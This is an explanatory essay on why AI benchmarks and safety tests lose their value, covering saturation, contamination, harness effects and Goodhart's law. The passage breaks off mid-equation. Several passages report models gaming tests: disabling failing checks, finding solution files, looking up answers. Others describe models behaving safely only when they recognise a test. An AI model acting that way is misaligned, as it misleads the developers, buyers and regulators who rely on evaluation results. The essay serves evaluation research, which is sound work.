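# How adversarial competition shortens the useful life of AI evaluation methods

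## What an AI evaluation is for and how it stops being useful

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, will do, or can be made to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold against people trying to misuse it. Evaluators also test detectors, which classify content or behaviour as fake, malicious or machine-made.

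Companies, buyers and governments act on the results of AI evaluations. This is sensible only while the results still track what the tests were designed to measure. Over time they stop doing so, sometimes because models improve and the tasks become too easy, and sometimes because a party with a stake in the result has adapted to the test.

### From one task to a published score

A coding benchmark might use 500 bugs that programmers reported and fixed in public software projects. Each test item contains a description of one bug, the code before the fix, and automatic checks that fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code.

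A harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and records what it does, then runs the test. It loads one item into an isolated computer, shows the model the description, and lets the model read files, edit them and run commands until it stops or uses up its budget. Finally, a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the answer counts as correct. Here the grader is a program that runs the checks. For essays or open-ended advice, it is often a second language model. If the model under test repairs 320 of the 500 bugs, the makers publish a score of 64%.

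The makers want to know how well the model repairs software in general, not whether it can fix those 500 bugs, which programmers fixed long ago. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls the ability behind the score the "measurement construct". The 64% is a proxy for that ability and reflects it less closely than it appears to.

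Chance accounts for some of the looseness. If the 500 bugs are a random sample of all such bugs, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, so a model that scores 66% may be no better than one that scores 64%. How the benchmark counts attempts matters more. A model that repairs a given bug on 30% of its attempts will repair it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, so a benchmark that accepts any success in five attempts measures something different from one that counts only the first.

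The harness and the wording of the prompt also affect the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on the format of the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an extreme case in which small changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 points. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the grader together, and anyone who wants a higher score can work on any of them.

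### The decisions that rest on scores

Buyers use evaluation scores to choose products. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement and implementation among the decisions that evaluations inform. Developers use evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to their 2025 releases because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Regulators have begun to write evaluations into rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the thing tested and not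 a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

Benchmark scores have long influenced funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces benchmarks back to a tool for funding decisions. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and a neural network's victory on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. More recently, chief executives have told shareholders how their models scored on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, according to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

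The useful life of an evaluation is the time during which its result still supports the decision its makers built it for. How long a benchmark stays useful therefore depends on what each user needs to decide. If the two best models on a 500-item coding benchmark score 97% and 98%, the gap is about as large as the standard error of the difference, so a buyer choosing between them learns almost nothing. A firm that wants to know whether a cheap small model can repair bugs at all can keep using the same benchmark for years. A safety team wants evidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, and a test stops providing that evidence once models begin to pass it, even if their scores are still far from the top.

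### Three ways for a score to lose its value

The simplest way an evaluation stops being useful is saturation, when the best models all score so close to the benchmark's ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling can be below 100%. If 25 of the 500 bugs have faulty checks that reject correct repairs, a model that doesn't cheat can score at most 95%. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore look for a narrowing spread among the leading models rather than a fixed score. The models in a saturated benchmark really do repair the bugs, but the test no longer has bugs hard enough to separate them.

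A score can also rise without any improvement in ability. The fixes for all 500 bugs are on the public internet, and a model trained on them may reproduce them from memory. This is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model may also cheat, or "reward hack", by exploiting the test or breaking its rules to raise its score instead of doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples such as looking up benchmark answers online, disabling failing checks, and finding solution files left in the test environment.

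Training on the test task is less clear-cut. A developer trains its model on thousands of similar bugs, but not on the 500 in the test. Some of the resulting gain is real skill at repairing bugs of that type, but a buyer who reads it as skill at programming in general is misled.

A score can also be accurate for the test but a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The imaginary benchmark describes every fault clearly, while a working programmer often gets a vague complaint from a customer and has to ask questions. A model can therefore earn its 64% fairly and still perform poorly at work. A more worrying reason that behaviour may fail to carry over is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that refuses dangerous requests only when the prompt resembles a test would pass a safety evaluation but comply with them in ordinary use. *A five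 step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar distinction between overinflated test results and test settings that differ materially from the real world.

Each of these failures requires different evidence and a different fix. Saturation is visible on a leaderboard, and harder items fix it for a while. To expose memorised answers, evaluators need fresh items of equal difficulty or a private test set that the tested model's developer cannot see. Neither helps against a model that disables the checks, because the same trick works just as well on new bugs. Adding more hidden or difficult items also will not reveal how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

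### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind much of this comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. That version is too broad, since it covers both a buyer's bad luck and a supplier's fraud. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the paper, G is the true goal and M is the metric. A "regulator" cannot see G and therefore accepts whatever has an M above some threshold. On the coding benchmark, G is skill at repairing software, M is the score, and the regulator could be a buyer.

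In the *regressional* variant, M is G plus random noise, so choosing the highest scorer selects partly for skill and partly for luck. Suppose skill varies between models with a variance of 1 and noise adds a variance of 0.25, both normally distributed. A model that scores 2 units above the average then has an expected skill of 2 / 1.25, or 1.6 units above it. Every test with imperfect precision has this problem, but the damage is mild, and a buyer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates the variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, considers it the easiest to beat for that reason. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* treats it as irreducible error that is beside the point of the law. That seems fair as long as extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works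 through the same equation and finds that the law is very weak when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough (technically, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the top scores a higher M goes with a *lower* G. A loophole that earns full marks with no skill would be such an extreme error.

In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. On the coding benchmark, a difference between 40% and 60% probably reflects skill, but one between 95% and 96% may reflect only which model happened to satisfy a few faulty checks.

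Selecting on an imperfect score is enough to produce either variant, even if no one tries to beat the test. The *causal* variant requires someone to act, though not in bad faith. If a teacher trains students in general exam technique, the results of two different exams no longer predict each other as well as they did. Similarly, if a developer drills its model on bug repair, the model's bug-repair score can become a worse predictor of how well it does other kinds of programming.

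Only the *adversarial* variant requires an agent with its own aims. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law on the corruption of social indicators, the agent sees the metric and then selects the options the regulator can choose from. For example, if graders favour confidently written answers and a supplier earns more from models that are cheap to run, the supplier can submit its cheap models only when they write confidently and its expensive ones only when they do not. The buyer picks the top scorer, believing it has chosen on quality, but gets the supplier's most profitable product. In another version, the regulator's own reward creates the problem. In the standard example, which is of doubtful historical accuracy, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and locals bred cobras to collect the reward.

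For a long time, this last variant seemed unlikely when the agent was the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set it aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies, but warned that later models might be. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

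Still, pressure on a measure doesn't always ruin it. Hardt points out in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that ImageNet supported real improvements through nearly a decade of fierce competition. Researchers later trained the main models of that era from scratch on a deliberately dissimilar dataset and got the same ranking, though the accuracy figures did not carry over. So a benchmark may still show which model is better well after its percentages have lost their meaning. Hardt doubts that this holds for language models, whose training data evaluators neither know nor control.

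### Who adapts, and what they can see

An adversary here is any party that adapts to an evaluation and gains from a result, or from getting around the test, in a way that the people relying on the test would not want. An adversary need not be malicious. What each one can do depends heavily on how much of the test it can observe.

Good evaluation results bring developers customers, investors and permission to release. Developers also see the most of the evaluation. With a public benchmark, they have the test items, the harness and the grader, and can run the test privately as often as they like. If the test set is private, they may see only their score, but that still gives them information, and they usually know what kind of task to expect.

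A model under test has no revenue to protect and gains only in the sense that training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that fooled a grader. During the test it can access the prompt, the tools and possibly other files. These may include the checks themselves or cues that the situation is artificial.

Criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that systematic data on how common these uses are is scarce. A forger rarely sees the test set a company used to measure its detector, but doesn't need to. The product either blocks an attempt or lets it through, and each result helps the forger with the next attempt. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who studies a particular defence and changes method in response. Less skilled criminals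 can now buy ready-made AI tools for attacks on underground markets, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

States seeking intelligence, influence and industrial standing can read published evaluations, and can run and alter any open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They can also change the conditions that an evaluation describes. Many risk assessments estimate marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available tools. When a laboratory in another country releases a capable open-weight model, that baseline changes immediately, even though the model that was assessed has not changed.

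### Adversaries or progress

Adversaries and real improvement in models can both make an evaluation less useful, and their effects can look identical from outside. Suppose the best score on the coding benchmark climbs from 40% to 95% in a year. If the same models then score 93% on 500 fresh bugs of equal difficulty, and the recordings show no tampering, the benchmark became less useful because models got better at repairing bugs. If they score 70%, about 25 of the 55 points came from something other than better bug repair. Similarly, a detector may fail because a forger studied it, or because image generators improved generally, without anyone trying to evade it.

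Ulurmak and Kurban set a demanding standard for calling an evaluation's failure adversarial. Saturation or sensitivity to prompts is not enough, because several mechanisms could produce either one. A researcher has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a misread prompt, a normal difference between test and use, or a mistake by the grader. A causal claim needs an experiment that varies the pressure on the test and measures the real ability separately. Ulurmak and Kurban also leave open whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than before. Showing that would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated histories of scores and proper estimates of uncertainty.

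## How quickly benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

To measure how quickly benchmarks lose their usefulness, researchers need a definition of saturation that works the same way on every benchmark. The simplest definition is a fixed score threshold. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counts a benchmark as surpassed once a model reaches 80%, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) sets the threshold at 90%. But a fixed threshold doesn't depend on how precise the benchmark is. A gap between 95% and 97% is far beyond chance on a benchmark with 10,000 items, but could easily be due to chance on one with 50.

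*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the gap between the leading models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. It expresses this comparison as an index between 0 and 1 and computes it for 60 benchmarks.

### The saturation index

The index uses the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard, written as fractions, from s₁ (the best) to s₅. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place:

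SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m ]

Here m is the "effective" number of items, set to the square root of the actual number, n. Dividing the gap by its error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the index is exp(−R²). If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap widens, the index falls towards 0. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

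If the best model scores 95% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 91%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The effective number of items is √500, or about 22.4, so the standard error is √[(0.0475 + 0.0819) / 22.4], or about 7.6 points. That makes R about 0.53 and the index about 0.76, so the benchmark is highly saturated. If all 500 items count instead, the standard error shrinks to 1.6 points, R rises to about 2.5, and the index drops to about 0.002, in the lowest band on the scale.

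Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the item count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full count the largest ones would have looked unsaturated almost automatically. A larger error is also defensible because changing the prompt format or harness can move a score by several points, however many items the benchmark has. But the square root is a compromise, not an estimate of that extra noise.

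The choice makes a large difference to the cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through: Math-500 (competition mathematics), LiveBench and LiveCodeBench (which add new questions over time), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts in many fields). The last column below shows the results of their calculation when every item is counted.

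| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | Index | Index if all items count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

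The order of the benchmarks stays the same. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar result across all 60 benchmarks. When they switched to the full item count, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore good evidence that Math-500 separates the best models less well than TruthfulQA does, but not that any particular benchmark has stopped separating them.

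The labels also fit poorly with ordinary statistics. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as statistically similar when R is at most 1.96, the usual 95% limit, but an R of 1.96 gives an index of only about 0.02, which is in their "low saturation" band. Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 1.23, so by that rule its top five models are indistinguishable, yet the paper describes the benchmark as keeping strong discriminative power.

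A benchmark needs an R below 0.6 to be labelled "high", and chance alone would seldom produce an R that low. If five equally good models had independent errors of the size the formula assumes, the gap between the best and worst of them would give an average R of about 1.6, for an index of about 0.07. Scores on many real leaderboards are much closer together than that. The square root probably overstates the noise, and the formula treats the scores as independent even though the models answer the same items and often fail the same ones.

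A last limitation is that the index has no term for the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but the leading models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, where models cluster well below the ceiling and a better model may spread the scores out again. The ceiling is also hard to estimate when faulty items put it below 100%, as on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These estimates are rough because each curve was fitted to only seven or eight data points.

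### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They also added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as the lack of benchmarks in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

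Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant, but when the researchers fitted a model to all the properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

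Benchmark size affects the index partly because the formula for the standard error includes the number of items, so for the same scores, a bigger benchmark automatically gets a lower index. The effect is still useful to know about, because more items make small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't show that large benchmarks are harder for models to master.

The 42.9% figure is more informative about speed than the age trend. If close to half of benchmarks are saturated within two years of release, there isn't much room for that share to rise with age. Deveci and Ataman studied 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models score highly on it. The old benchmarks in the sample may therefore be the ones that saturated slowly, which would make the age trend look flatter than it is.

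Deveci and Ataman's own figures show a steeper pattern. Models from at least one of the three companies had passed 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two from before 2023. An 80% score isn't saturation, and the 2025 benchmarks had been out for only a few months. But very few of the older benchmarks these companies used were still difficult for their models.

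Akhtar and colleagues also tested several features that people expect to protect a benchmark. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although age still complicates the comparison.

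Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation, and this result attracted the most attention. The evidence for it is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit. If private benchmarks became saturated at the same 48% rate as the whole group, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that outcome would not have passed the usual 5% test for a real difference.

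### From launch to ceiling

Measuring how long a benchmark stays useful requires following it from its launch, which a snapshot of 60 benchmarks cannot do. Recent benchmarks have worn out very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists days or weeks. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, puts a model into small puzzle games whose rules it must work out for itself.

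The launch scores were about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026) and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The scores in between come from a Russian news report, Newsinfo's *ИИ решает задачи, на которые учёные тратят месяцы*, and from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The latest scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

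| Benchmark | Date | Best reported score | Items and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 (launch) | about 5% | original set of 50 problems |
| | October 2025 | 12.5% (GPT-5 Pro) | 6 of 48 original problems |
| | around the start of 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 15 of 48, run by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| | mid-2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | corrected set (v2), Epoch AI's standard harness |
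| | September 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | corrected set (v2), as OpenAI reports it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | 0.5% | ARC Prize's test at release |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI's harness |

The Tier 4 scores rose from near the floor to near the ceiling in about 14 months, but they do not form one continuous series. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The jump from 31% to 88% does not measure only progress in mathematics, because some of the problems and the way of running them also changed, but the corrections cannot explain most of it. On the corrected set, The Decoder gives GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, and GPT-6 Astra then reached 98%.

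A model's score also depends on how the benchmark counts attempts. According to Newsinfo, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in a run through the ChatGPT website and six in a run through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so its score could be reported as 12.5% for either run alone or 16.7% for both combined.

Tier 4 was also bound to saturate early because it is so small. Each problem on the corrected set is worth 2.3 points, so GPT-6 Astra's 10-point lead over Claude Fable 5 amounts to about four problems. Even when all 43 problems count, the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points, which puts the lead at slightly less than two standard errors.

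On ARC-AGI-3, the harness matters more than the items. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the company tripled GPT-5.6's scores without changing the model. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed the history of a long game. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

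GPT-6 Astra's score in September also depended on the harness. ARC Prize measured 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's harness, the model scored 99.9%. The higher score left almost no room for improvement within six months of the benchmark's launch, while the lower one left 37 points. Constantin adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the model's launch, which makes the record even harder to follow.

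Each harness is reasonable for a different purpose. A buyer who will use OpenAI's tools wants to know what the model can do with them. Someone comparing companies needs every model to have the same tools, so 62.7% is the better number for that comparison. When a launch score and a later score come from different harnesses, the whole difference should not be attributed to the model.

Scores on the earlier ARC-AGI tests cannot extend this history backwards because they measure a different ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", while ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to adapt to a new environment as it acts. Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading models when their Math-500 scores were within a single point of each other. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the first- and fifth-placed models on Humanity's Last Exam were 11.4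 points apart.

By late 2026, developers were already moving on from all four of these tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and the launch graphs listed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, omit FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam. Their replacements include Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, and Terminal-Bench-Science. Because of this habit, which Deveci and Ataman described, public results on an old benchmark often stop just when they would show whether the remaining differences between models were real.

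The replacement benchmarks have the same precision problems. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If the tasks were pass or fail and both models passed about half, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. The test gives partial credit, which reduces the error, but buyers should still be cautious about a 5.5-point lead.

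Combining many benchmarks into one score does not remove the difficulty of telling the best models apart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with a score of 65. That score is for the model's maximum setting; at a lower setting, according to thezvi, the leading models all tie at 62.

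Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance are especially vulnerable, since officials often cannot update them as quickly as the benchmarks go stale. They consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, because a high score on it creates false confidence that the question is settled. A rule written around Tier 4 in July 2025 would have needed replacing before the end of 2026.

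### Why saturation alone does not prove gaming

When a benchmark goes from 5% to 98% in 14 months, it is tempting to conclude that developers trained on the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple formula that shows why this does not follow. It describes how much a single test item helps to tell the leading models apart:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

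Difficulty and capability are on the same scale. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls as they move apart, because an item that every model solves or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become. It rises if the item is in the training data, if close variants are public, or if developers have tuned their models to the benchmark's format or scoring rule.

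Esposito and Zhang leave the exact shape of φ open, so this example uses φ(x) = exp(−x²/2), a bell curve with a peak of 1. An item then has its full power when its difficulty matches the capability of the best models. If capability rises by 1.5 units and nobody has seen that item, its power falls to exp(−1.125), or 32%. If exposure also reaches 0.6, only 40% of that remains, which is 13% of the original power.

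Suppose an item has 13% of its power to tell models apart left. A real gain in capability of about 2 units, with no exposure, would produce this result, but so would an exposure of 0.87 with no gain in capability. Researchers can't tell from the loss of power alone which of these happened, or whether it was a mixture of both. The same is true of a whole benchmark whose scores have bunched together.

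The formula also accounts for the early part of a benchmark's life. Suppose a benchmark has three unexposed items, of difficulty 0, 1.5 and 3. When capability is 0, their combined power is 1.34, mostly from the easiest item. At a capability of 1.5, the total rises to 1.65, because the middle item is at its peak and the other two still contribute a little. At 4.5, it falls to 0.34, nearly all from the hardest item. Tier 4 followed a similar course. At launch, most of its problems were too hard to separate the models, and for a while it became more useful as they improved.

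Esposito and Zhang link this total to the reliability of the score. In their model, the random error in a benchmark score is inversely proportional to the combined power of its items, so a fall from 1.65 to 0.34 multiplies the variance of that error by about 24. They treat the upward bias from leaked items as a separate term, which adding or improving items does not necessarily remove. Their analysis is theoretical, and applying the formula would require estimates of exposure and difficulty, which they do not provide for any real benchmark.

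Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 benchmarks, think that repeated optimisation against a fixed target drives saturation, but they acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify the cause. Rising capability could also explain their results. As a benchmark ages, models get better and its items become more exposed, so a link between age and saturation fits either explanation. A private test set can only slow the exposure. If most saturation comes from rising capability, private and public benchmarks would saturate at similar rates even if secrecy prevented every leak.

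Gaming can also cause the opposite mistake by making a benchmark look less saturated than it is. Suppose five equally capable models each score 80% on a 500-item benchmark. Their scores are identical, so the saturation index is 1. If one developer then trains on leaked items and its model rises to 90%, the index drops to 0.41. The benchmark now appears to separate the leading models quite well, but the gap comes entirely from training on the leaked items.

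## How developers train towards a known test

A developer can raise its model's test score by training it on leaked test items, or just on similar tasks. Researchers regard leaked items as a fault in the evaluation. Many accept training on similar tasks as normal, although it can distort a comparison between models just as much.

### How test items get into training data

A bug is usually public long before it becomes a test item. A user reports it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone posts a fix, others discuss it, and the project's maintainers mention it in the release notes. Benchmark-makers later copy the report, the fix and the checks into a dataset and publish that too. Other people copy the project, republish the dataset or quote from it. When a developer next collects web pages and code to train a model, it picks up some of these copies. The more copies there are,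 the more likely the model is to reproduce the fix.

Developers try to remove test items by searching their training data for matching passages. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, cites research on how paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark can get past this search, because they repeat the content without sharing long strings with the original. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check left out the reference answers, so it could miss a training task that gave away an answer without resembling the question. It would also be much harder to run on a web-scale collection of trillions of words.

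A developer that wants a higher score can skip the search for test items in its training data, or deliberately add test items after having another model reword them. Both methods produce much the same model, so testing it can show that it was exposed to the items, but not whether the developer intended this.

### How researchers detect contamination

One method is to test the model on a second version of the benchmark, with new items of equal difficulty. Writing hundreds of new bugs takes a lot of work, so in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised existing ones from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and change requests. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around each bug so that it behaved the same way. They then ran the projects' own checks to confirm that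 the rewritten code still worked and the bug was still there.

| Model | Tasks | Original score | Disguised score | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | all 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | all 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | all 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2.0. Models also took more steps, mostly to navigate the code. On one bug in Django, a popular web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and arrived at the same fix.

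These falls measure useful knowledge of a codebase as well as memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django well works faster in it, and a company that uses Django would want that knowledge. The disguise might also make the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The method can also miss contamination, because a model that remembers the logic of a fix may still apply it under new names.

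Evaluators can try to avoid testing a model on material it has already seen by using only items that date from after its training data ended. This fails when new items contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code projects created in the last three months of 2023, after the reported cut-off dates of three models. About 15% of the projects still showed strong signs of memorisation. One of these was a collection of Java teaching projects, and similar material had been on GitHub since 2018.

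Old and new items are also hard to compare because they may differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, but nobody can attribute the 30-point gap to contamination without knowing that the two sets are equally hard. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the makers of SWE-bench argued early on that difficulty did not depend on the date of the bug. That was some reassurance about the models of the time, but little about later models, whose training data could include every item.

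A third method is to hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. Chen and colleagues gave models a task's identifier and small pieces of its description, but no access to the code. Human experts then checked the answers for details that were not in the prompt. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or the checks for more than 18%.

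*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files from elsewhere. Some of this recall may be good guessing, since a clear bug report often suggests which file is at fault. Recalling the exact text of a fix is stronger evidence that a model saw the item in training. A model that cannot recite an item may still have learned enough from it to solve it. Researchers can also measure how predictable an item's text is to a model, but this requires probabilities that most commercial services do not release.

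*E2E-SWE* (2026) checks models' answers for copying. It asked models to build 186 programs from scratch and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original program (a token is a word or piece of code). Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had more than 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models had no tasks above that level. This method detects near-verbatim copying but not a remembered solution written differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little overlap on its own tasks but acknowledges that this does not prove there was no contamination.

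Recall and overlap also do not show how many points a model gained. A study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), came closer to measuring this. On two older coding benchmarks, they found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the problems most similar to a model's training data and on those least similar. Part of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

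### Practising the task without the answers

None of these methods is designed to detect training on the test task. Some developers add question-and-answer data to a model's early training. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their mix of training data partly based on which mix did best on benchmarks.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect with 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. They used two benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models might simply have used more computing power, so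 the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

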